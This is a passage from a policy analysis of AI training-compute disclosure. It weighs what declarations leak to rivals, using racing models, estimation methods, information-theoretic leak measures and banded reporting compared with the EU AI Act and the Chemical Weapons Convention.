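If information makes rivals hurry, it may also lead them to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known attempt to model this. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

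With n teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know (with a ceiling of 1 in each case):

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, s = μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, the winner chooses s = x / (ne − e + 1).
- If all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The last formula follows from the second team's incentive to take risks. If the leader chose more safety than Δ / e, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety far enough to win. A leader with a narrow lead can therefore choose only a little safety without giving the second team a reason to do this.

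Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about each other and themselves. The formulas give a more mixed picture. These are the average chances of disaster with two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
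| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when companies don't know even their own capabilities, but AI companies test their own models and can't return to that state. Declaring training compute moves them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That makes no difference on average in the first row, lowers the risk in the second and raises it in the third. In later work on international technology races, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that information about rivals doesn't always raise the risk.

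The model also holds capabilities fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a trailing team learns from a rival's declaration that training can take less compute, works out how, and narrows the gap. In the public case, a narrower gap means less safety, so this omission probably makes disclosure look better than it is.

However, teams may start with false beliefs rather than uncertainty. If the leader is ahead by 0.5 but both teams think the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 at full enmity. Correcting the mistake raises it to 0.5. The Cold War "missile gap" is the standard example of such an exaggerated fear. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers from 50–100 to 10–25. The correction removed a reason for panic, although the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

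That argument doesn't fit training compute well, because fewer missiles meant a weaker opponent, while a lower compute total for a model that everyone has already tested means more efficient training. McCandlish said in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. A competitor who believed him could worry less about the size of Anthropic's training runs but would have more reason to worry about its methods. Investors drew the same kind of conclusion from DeepSeek's chip-hours in January 2025, and the low total frightened them more than a high one would have.

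## How much a declaration adds to what rivals already know

Outsiders already estimate the compute behind models whose developers publish nothing, so a declaration adds only what rivals could not have worked out themselves. For many models from 2023 and 2024, it would have added fairly little. It adds more for the closed flagships of 2026, because their developers no longer publish the details that the best estimation methods need.

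### How outsiders estimate undeclared compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and in the companies scored, but some developers did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

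If a developer reveals its chips and the length of the run, outsiders can estimate the compute. They have to guess utilisation, but Epoch AI finds that it is usually between 30% and 50% for large runs, so a wrong guess rarely changes the estimate by more than a factor of 1.7. The number of chips and the duration are harder to find. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of both and arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For xAI's Grok models, it used known hardware and training times along with public statements by the company and Elon Musk.

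Satellite images show the size of a data centre and its cooling and electrical equipment, so analysts can estimate how much power it draws. By Epoch AI's figures, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the building's cooling. A site that draws 138 megawatts could therefore hold 100,000 H100s, which would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The images don't show whether those chips spent the 90 days on one training run, on several, or on answering customers' questions, so this figure is an upper limit on the training compute the site could have supplied in that time. The developer may have trained the model across several sites.

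Financial figures have the same weakness. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the whole $10 billion had been spent renting H100s at $2 an hour, the chips could have performed about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But the spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would account for less than 2% of that compute. A rival could try to narrow this down with Anthropic's published snapshot of its compute allocation, but would still have to guess how the training compute was divided between models.

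Extrapolating from spending can also mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's annual rate of spending has since grown about 92-fold, so a rival who assumed that training runs grew at the same rate would expect a flagship of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. Anthropic has now disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that.

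Other outsiders base their estimates on the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that 48,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 and GB300 racks have been sold so far, though it acknowledges that it knows little about the architecture of closed frontier models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used Anthropic's overall compute supply to guess that the company trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes the guess, notes that the longer-term trend in training compute gives roughly the same figure. This agreement is only weak evidence, because a developer can put more of its chips into experiments or serving customers, and its training compute would then differ from both estimates.

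Developers also reveal training costs in passing. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred training compute of between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Customer prices are less useful because they give only an upper limit on active parameters.

When none of this is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it plots the scores of models with known compute against their compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median of the estimates from all the tests.

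Employees who change companies may be a rival's best source. Someone who worked on a training run may know its compute exactly, though confidentiality agreements usually forbid them to tell a new employer. Outsiders can't tell how often such information is shared or how accurate it is. If a rival has already learned the compute figure from someone it hired, a declaration only confirms that figure.

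### How accurate the estimates have been

Epoch AI tested its benchmark method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method put Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third below the true 3.8 × 10^25. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.6 times the true figure.

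The test was easier than estimating the compute of current models would be. The hidden models were open ones from about the same period as the models used to fit the curves. Epoch AI declined to use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computing they do while answering, and almost every flagship is now a reasoning model. It also declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models on the curve. Training methods had improved by then, so the estimate would probably have been too high. For the same reason, the method overstates the compute used by any developer that trains more efficiently than its peers.

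Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes by how far off it thinks they could be. The true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate nine times out of ten. These ranges are easier to work with in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the three classes have standard deviations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 decades. A standard deviation of 0.3 decades means the true value lies within a factor of two of the estimate about two times in three.

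In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for fourteen and speculative for ten. Eight of the speculative entries had no figure. None of the models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies whose declarations would matter most, was in the high-precision group.

### Measuring the leak in bits

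Information theory measures a gain in knowledge in bits. A rival gains one bit when its uncertainty halves, for instance from 0.6 decades to 0.3. For model size, N = √(C / 6r), so errors in C and r count for only half as much in N. If the two errors are independent:

uncertainty in N = ½ × √(uncertainty in C² + uncertainty in r²)

Suppose a rival is unsure of both C and r by 0.5 decades. Its uncertainty about N is then half the square root of 0.5, or 0.35 decades, a factor of about 2.3 either way. If the rival learns C exactly, only the uncertainty about r remains, and its uncertainty about N falls to half of 0.5, or 0.25 decades, a factor of about 1.8. This reduction amounts to half a bit of information.

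| Uncertainty in C (decades) | Uncertainty in r (decades) | Uncertainty in N before | Uncertainty in N after an exact C | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

The gain is bigger for a rival that knew little about C, and for one that already knows a lot about r. A competitor with a good idea of how the developer designs its models can estimate model size fairly precisely from a compute figure that would be of little use to a newcomer.

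Both values of r in the table are realistic for open models. The ratios for the seven 2026 models compared earlier have a standard deviation of 0.45 decades, but for the four flagships it is only 0.2. The lower half of the table may therefore apply to a rival who knows that a declaration covers a flagship. This assumes that closed flagships follow the same pattern, which no outsider can confirm.

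Developers also change r over time, which adds to the uncertainty about it. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, which used much more compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B but kept the model the same size. A rival who knew both compute totals exactly but assumed a constant r would have wrongly inferred that the model had grown.

For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, N is public, so a rival is as uncertain about D as it is about r, perhaps 0.2 decades for a flagship. A declaration accurate to within 30% reduces that uncertainty to about 0.08 decades, a gain of 1.3 bits.

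### McCandlish's statement

Anthropic provided a natural experiment on 4 December 2026, when it volunteered a rough ceiling on training compute. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom 机器之心 identifies as the company's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, published that day.

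自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish, like Kaplan, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He argued that regulation based on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can therefore miss capable models. According to IT之家, he said that relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

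McCandlish made the disclosure despite the competitive disadvantage, and there are reasons to believe him. Colleagues and auditors could contradict an executive who understated training compute in public. He also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because, he believes, it trains more efficiently. But a claim to do more with less is good advertising, and no outside body has checked this one.

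The statement was also imprecise, since McCandlish named no model and gave no exact figure. Within hours, backslashN had summarised it as covering Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part", and Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, replied that it covered most of the year's Claude releases. The difference matters because a company can release several models trained with little compute for every one trained with a lot. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, and possibly Opus 5.0 did as well. He thought the Mythos and Fable models could have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

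### How Nesov revised his estimates

Nesov based his earlier guess for Opus 4.x, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the number of chips Anthropic could have used. He relied partly on the company's December 2024 remark that a planned cluster would have five times the computing power behind its leading models. After McCandlish's statement, he considered a quarter of that figure and adjusted his other estimates to fit.

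| Nesov's guesses for Opus 4.x | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | about 7.5 × 10^25 | 4 times |
| Cluster (H100s) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2 times |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 | – |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion | 1.4 times |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 | 2 times |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion | 2.9 times |

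Both sets of guesses fit C ≈ 6ND. Before the statement, 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion gives 3.04 × 10^26. Afterwards, 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter of 3 × 10^26. Nesov didn't give the token counts, but they follow from multiplying his parameter counts by his tokens-per-parameter ratios. They changed more than anything else in the table except compute.

The reason is that he based the adjustment on Anthropic's prices as well as on compute. If he had kept 120 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute would have meant half the size, or about 325 billion active parameters, and half the tokens, about 39 trillion. But a smaller model costs less to run, and Anthropic's prices had not changed, so halving the model would have implied higher profit margins than the figures he was using. He could have avoided this by assuming that Anthropic's chips run at only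 about 30% of their capacity when serving customers, instead of the 60% to 70% he had assumed before. He compromised by assuming about 40% of capacity and a somewhat larger model trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

Prices and margins thus kept his estimate of N fairly high, so most of the reduction in compute came from lowering D. A rival with independent evidence of a model's size can use a compute figure mainly to estimate how much data the model was trained on, much as it could with an open-weight model.

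The revised sizes are still one analyst's guesses. At 400 tokens per parameter, the ratio that fitted most of the open flagships, the same 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP would imply 177 billion active parameters and 71 trillion tokens. That parameter count is less than half of Nesov's new estimate, and the token count is close to his old one. The number formats are also guesses, because McCandlish didn't mention chips or formats. FP8 training on fewer chips, or for less time, would fit his statement equally well.

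Nesov also cut his forecast for the 2027 frontier model to a quarter of what it had been. A rival can use one reliable figure to correct its whole method of estimating a developer's compute, and the correction then applies to models whose compute no one has declared.

### What the statement was worth

Nesov gave no margin of error, so measuring how much he learned requires assuming one. Suppose a rival's estimate for Opus 4.x was centred on 3 × 10^26 FLOP with an uncertainty of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the smallest of Epoch AI's three classes. The ceiling of 10^26 is 0.48 orders of magnitude, or 1.6 standard deviations, below that centre, so the rival would have put the chance of a figure below the ceiling at about 6%.

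Learning that something with a 6% probability is true provides log₂(1/0.06), or about 4, bits of information. After ruling out everything above 10^26 FLOP, the rival would have a new best guess of about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the figure Nesov reached by hand.

The four bits reflect both how far the rival's estimate moved and how much it narrowed, while the earlier table counts only the narrowing. The rival's uncertainty about C narrows from 0.3 decades to about 0.11, which is worth 1.4 bits. For model size, the narrowing is worth only 0.2 bits if r is uncertain by 0.5 decades, and 0.65 bits if r is uncertain by 0.2 decades. So the rival learned that it had been badly wrong about compute, and it should probably halve its estimate of the model's size, but its margin of error on size would still be large.

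A less confident rival would have learned less from the statement. With the same central guess but an uncertainty of 0.6 decades, it would have put the chance of a figure below 10^26 at 21% and gained 2.2 bits. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it rated speculative, was 1.5 × 10^26. Someone who applied that estimate to the later Opus models, with an uncertainty of 0.9 decades, would have put the chance at 42% and gained only 1.2 bits.

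All of these figures assume that the statement definitely covers the model in question, but McCandlish said "most". Suppose the confident rival ends up 70% sure that Opus 4.x used less than 10^26 FLOP, having started at 6%. The gain is then the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the two possibilities, weighted by the new probabilities:

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.06) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.94) ≈ 2 bits

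By not naming the models, McCandlish may have halved what this rival learned about any one of them.

By the same arithmetic, a verified figure is worth more than a rumour. Suppose the confident rival hears from a former employee that Opus 4.x used less than 10^26 FLOP. The rival thinks such a source would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Its belief rises from 6% to only 20%, a gain of less than 0.2 bits, whereas a verified declaration of the same fact would be worth the full 4 bits. A rumour that confirms what a rival already thinks changes little. Verification adds most when the truth is surprising, because a rival can easily dismiss a rumour that contradicts what it thinks.

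A verified declaration is also easier for a rival to use than a rumour, because it applies to a named model and follows known counting rules. A rumoured figure may or may not include reinforcement learning or abandoned runs. A manager who wants to change a training budget can more easily cite an official figure to colleagues than a rumour that may have been planted.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's competitors learned from the statement, because Nesov works from public information and they may have other sources. OpenAI and Google train similar models, hire from the same pool of researchers and can compare Claude's abilities with the results of their own runs. If their estimates for Opus 4.x were already close to 10^26, they learned little. McCandlish's remark that people overestimate Anthropic's compute doesn't settle this, since he didn't say which people he meant.

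### A different kind of reader

Some of the first readers worried more about states breaking an agreement than about competitors. backslashN brought up Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish algorithmic advances while inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than Plan A assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous and unmonitored ones can catch up sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause couldn't last as long.

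The difference between the old and new figures matters a lot to someone trying to hide a training run. At 40% utilisation, a year-long run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 24,000 H100s and 33 megawatts, while one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts.

Nesov was less alarmed, because the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0 had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since had cut the requirement by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A cheater would also need those methods, which a compute figure doesn't describe. But the figure does give a state considering a secret run some idea of how large a cluster it would have to hide.

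## Reporting compute in broad bands

A developer that doesn't want to reveal its exact training compute could declare a band instead, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Rivals learn little from a band they already expected, but can learn a lot from one that surprises them. The verifier learns less from a band than from an exact figure, and can't tell from the band whether the developer complied if the treaty limit falls inside it.

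### How much a band reveals on average

If a rival thought a label had probability p, reading it gives the rival log₂(1/p) bits. The expected leak is the average over all the possible labels, weighted by how likely the rival thought each one was:

expected leak = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Information theorists call this sum the entropy of the label. It depends on the rival's beliefs as well as on the bands, so the same declaration can reveal more to one reader than to another.

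Suppose there is a single line at 10^26 FLOP, and the rival's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 decades. If its best guess is 2 × 10^26, the line is one standard deviation below the guess, so the rival gives "below" a 16% chance and the expected leak is 0.63 bits. If its best guess is 3 × 10^26, "below" has only a 6% chance and the expected leak drops to 0.31 bits. In that second case, the rival would learn less than 0.1 bits from "above" but about 4 bits from "below", as with McCandlish's statement.

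For comparison, a rival with the same uncertainty gains about 2 bits of information from a figure accurate to within 30%. The next table covers bands that each span a factor of ten, for a rival whose best guess is in the middle of a band.

| Rival's uncertainty (decades) | Expected leak from the band (bits) | Expected leak from a figure accurate to 30% (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
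| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Reporting a band instead of the exact figure withholds about 1.5 bits in every row, but a poorly informed rival still learns more from the band than a well-informed one. A band conceals information only if it is wider than the rival's own uncertainty. For example, bands covering only a factor of two (0.3 decades) would give the rival in the first row about 2 bits, as much as the exact figure would.

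### Edges, jumps and combinations

Bands reveal more when a model's compute is close to a boundary between two bands. A rival whose best guess is exactly on the boundary learns a full bit from either label, and its uncertainty falls from 0.3 orders of magnitude to 0.18. Developers may also stop training just short of a boundary that triggers legal duties. If rivals expect this, they will interpret "10^25 to 10^26" on a flagship model as something like 9 × 10^25.

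A change of band between two models reveals more than either band alone. If a developer's compute grows a little over twofold between flagships, and one flagship is below 10^26 FLOP and the next above it, the first must have used at least 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the second at most 2.1 × 10^26. This narrows both totals to within a factor of about two, even though each band spans a factor of ten. The time between changes also shows how fast compute is growing. If the developer releases a flagship every six months, and the first one above 10^26 comes 18 months after the first one above 10^25, compute took between 12 and 24 months to grow tenfold, which is 3.2-fold to 10-fold growth a year.

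A rival can combine several broad facts into a narrow estimate. Suppose a developer declares compute of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 100 to 500 billion active parameters and a training time under one month. At 400 tokens per parameter, a model with at least 100 billion active parameters needs at least 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If satellite images suggest that the developer's site holds no more than 50,000 H100s, a month of training at 40% utilisation could supply at most 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rival has then narrowed a tenfold range to about twofold. If the developer could have used as few as 250 tokens per parameter, the lower limit drops to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the range is still only about threefold.

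Anthropic released two broad facts about the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was the rough cost that Epoch AI used for its estimate, a "few tens of millions" of dollars. The other, according to a note posted by Willison (2025), was that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, which gives only an upper limit on compute. If the cost was $20 million to $60 million, spent on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, it implies 1.4 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The cost revealed more about compute than the band did, so a developer that wants to disclose compute only as a broad band also has to be vague about cost.

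### Dated crossings

Dates can reveal almost everything a band is meant to hide. Suppose an agreement requires developers to give notice on the day a run crosses each band's edge, and a run crosses 10^25 FLOP and then 10^26 FLOP 26 days later. It performed 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2.25 million seconds, so it averaged about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

The rival can then estimate the run's start date and total compute. At that speed, the run began about three days before it passed 10^25. If it ends 30 days after passing 10^26, the total is about 2 × 10^26, so the rival has a specific figure even though the developer declared only bands.

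The EU's rules reveal less than this. The European Commission allows developers up to two weeks to report that a model has crossed the threshold, so a 26-day gap between two notices could mean the crossings were anywhere from 12 to 40 days apart. The inferred speed would then be uncertain by a factor of more than three. The EU also has only one threshold for the most capable models, and a notice sent before training reports a planned crossing rather than an actual one.

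An article of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list in effect shows which models are above the Act's compute threshold, but only roughly, because the Commission can add a model for reasons other than compute and can accept a developer's argument that a model above the threshold doesn't belong on the list.

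### The EU's documentation form

The EU already uses bands in the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The form, which Oliver and Bommasani published in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specifies which answers may go to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities, and to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model.

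| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, at least one significant figure | Range | – |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | – |
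| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | – |
| Compute used to run the model on a test task | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | – |

The form's ranges for training time are less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, and more than six months. It has eight ranges for parameters, and the top three are 100 to 500 billion, 500 billion to 1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion. Under the AI Act, developers must give downstream providers the "number of parameters", according to the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, so the form requires less precision than the law's wording.

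Some of these ranges are too narrow to hide much. The range from 500 billion to 1 trillion spans a factor of two, which is less than most rivals' uncertainty about a closed model. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 both fall in the open-ended top range, although Kimi K3 is 1.7 times as large. Developers must offer the parameter range to downstream providers without waiting for a request, subject to confidentiality safeguards, and a rival may be one of those providers. The range on the form is for total parameters, so a rival would still have to guess how many are active.

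The compute field gives national authorities an order of magnitude, "e.g. 10^24", but the form doesn't say how to round. If developers round down, "10^25" means 10^25 to 10^26. If they round to the nearest power of ten, it means about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, and a reader can't tell which side of the EU's threshold the model is on.

National authorities can also calculate the compute from other fields. Suppose a model's form lists training compute of "10^25", 3 × 10^13 training tokens, and 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. That is 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per generated token, or about 105 billion active parameters at 2 FLOP per parameter. The 6ND formula gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and rounding in the two inputs leaves a range of only 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^25.

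Because this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, it is more useful to a rival than the declared total. It would be too low if the developer trained on its data several times but counted it only once in the reported dataset size. The reported energy use provides a check on the estimate. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 98,000 megawatt-hours, so a reported 19,000 megawatt-hours would also imply about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This check would be rougher if the authority didn't know which chips the developer used.

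The form limits this risk by restricting access. The AI Office must request the information, for itself or for a national authority, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. The recipients must keep it confidential. The AI Office gained the power to demand documents on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. An authority would have to rely on the bands if it received only the compute, parameter and training-time fields, but not if it also received the data and energy fields.

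### Production ranges in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control precedent for reporting in bands. It lists 17 chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been or could be used to make weapons but that industry also produces in bulk. Chemical companies have commercial reasons to hide their exact output, much as AI developers have commercial reasons to hide their exact compute.

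The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a declaration for every site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in a year. The declaration gives the amount as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. The top of each of the first four ranges is 5 to 10 times the bottom.

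The lowest two edges match the treaty's own thresholds. According to UK government guidance, a site must declare at 30 tonnes, and the treaty body can inspect it at 200 tonnes. If a site makes a single chemical, inspectors can therefore tell from the range alone whether it qualifies for inspection. But the inspection threshold applies to an aggregate. If the aggregate covers several chemicals, a site making 150 tonnes each of two would qualify even though both are in the lowest range. A compute agreement would have a similar gap if a developer could split one large training effort into several runs and declare each separately.

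Access to even these broad ranges is restricted. Other member states can ask for a list of declared sites, with their locations, owners and the chemicals they make, but the paragraph that gives them this right leaves out the production ranges. Each state also declares its national production total for each chemical. If only one plant in the country makes a chemical, anyone who sees the total knows that plant's output. A national compute total would likewise reveal how much compute a country's only frontier developer used.

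The treaty mostly avoids revealing the date of a crossing because states declare production by calendar year. They declare past production within 90 days of the year's end and planned production at least 60 days before the year begins. The exception is extra production planned after that, which a state must declare at least five days in advance.

The ranges work partly because inspectors can visit. The treaty body chooses sites by weighted random selection and gives the state 120 hours' notice. An inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see production records only if the state agrees that this would help. They check that the site's activity matches its declaration and, above all, that the site isn't making the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1. Verifying training compute is harder because exceeding the limit may be the only violation to look for.

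### What the verifier loses

A band that straddles the limit cannot show compliance. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer declares 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, it may have used anywhere from about a third of the limit to three times the limit. Even if one band ends at 10^26, the problem remains when measurements are imprecise. Under the Commission's 30% tolerance, a developer could be sure of staying within the limit only if its estimate was no higher than 7.7 × 10^25.

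The choice of method can also change the label. The Commission lets developers calculate compute from either chip use or the model's design. If the two methods give 9.5 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26, a developer could report the lower figure to stay below the limit. An agreement should therefore specify a method or require both results.

Bands also make it harder to detect secret training by comparing declared totals with sensor readings, as Baker and colleagues propose. Suppose a company declares five runs in the band from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and accurate sensors show that its chips performed 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared runs could total anything from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, so the verifier can't tell whether anything is missing. If the company had instead declared 6 × 10^25 for each run, the total would be 3 × 10^26, or 3.9 × 10^26 if each run actually used 30% more than declared. Even allowing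 for errors of that size, the verifier would know that at least 10^25 FLOP was unaccounted for.

Wide bands also hide growth. A developer could go from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninefold increase, without changing its label. Spending on compute is reportedly growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their training runs grew at those rates, Anthropic could take about 20 months to cross a tenfold band and OpenAI about 25. Spending is a poor guide to the size of individual runs, but a reader who sees only the labels might miss this growth for nearly two years.

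Fixed band edges also go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. New edges should apply only to new models, because declaring an old model again under new edges can reveal its compute more precisely. If a developer first declares 10^25 to 10^26 for a model and later declares 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, readers can conclude that it used between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26.

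### Edges for a limit of 10^26

For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable scheme would have three public labels: below 10^25, 10^25 to 10^26, and above 10^26. The verifier would receive the exact figure and the method behind it. The developer would choose the label using the top of its margin of error, so that "10^25 to 10^26" always meant the model was within the limit. It would publish one label per model, on a fixed calendar date after training ended, so that rivals could not learn when a training run crossed from one band to the next.

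Three hypothetical developers show how this would work:

- Developer A used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rival's best guess is correct.
- Developer B used 1.5 × 10^25 last year and 7 × 10^25 this year. The rival's guess for the new model is correct.
- Developer C used 9 × 10^25, but the rival's best guess is 2 × 10^26.

The table gives the expected information leak, in bits, to a rival whose uncertainty about the training compute is 0.3 orders of magnitude. It compares the proposed bands with two alternatives, one with one fewer band edge and one with one more.

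| Developer | Edge at 10^26 only | Edges at 10^25 and 10^26 (proposed) | Edges at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 | Figure accurate to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 2.0 |
| B (this year's model) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

The edge at 10^25 reveals about 0.6 bits about Developer A's training compute. If its model is already on the Commission's public list, and the rival takes that to mean the model is above 10^25, the proposed scheme reveals only 0.09 bits more. That is a good reason to use an edge that another law has already made public. This wouldn't help a developer that doesn't sell in the EU or that keeps the model for internal use.

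Developer B's compute grew 4.7-fold but stayed in the same band. The verifier would see this growth in the exact figures, but other parties to the agreement would not. Adding a band boundary at 3 × 10^25 would let them see that B's compute had grown, but it would also reveal about 0.4 more bits of information about B and 0.75 more about A. The verifier could instead publish average growth across several developers, which would reveal the trend without revealing each company's share of it.

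Developer C is the hardest case. It has to reduce its margin of error from 30% to 11% before it can use the compliant label. The rival doesn't expect that label, so seeing it gives the rival 2.7 bits of information. The rival's best guess falls from 2 × 10^26 to about 7.5 × 10^25, and its uncertainty falls from 0.3 to 0.13 decades. The compliant label therefore reveals the most about the developers that rivals most suspect of breaking the limit. Changing the lower edges barely reduces this leak, because it comes from the edge at 10^26, which the agreement needs.

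This leak should shrink if the agreement works. A rival already 95% sure that Developer C complies gains only 0.07 bits from the compliant label. But that rival might also expect a leading developer to use nearly all of its allowance, and so guess 9 × 10^25 without any declaration.

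## Delayed publication, restricted access and proofs of compliance

A developer can also protect an exact compute figure by publishing it late, showing it to fewer people, or proving that it is below a limit without revealing it. Delay protects a developer's plans fairly well, because plans go out of date, but it protects what the figure shows about efficiency less. A developer can also delay only publication, because a verifier has to check a limit on training compute before the run exceeds it.

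### How fast a compute figure ages

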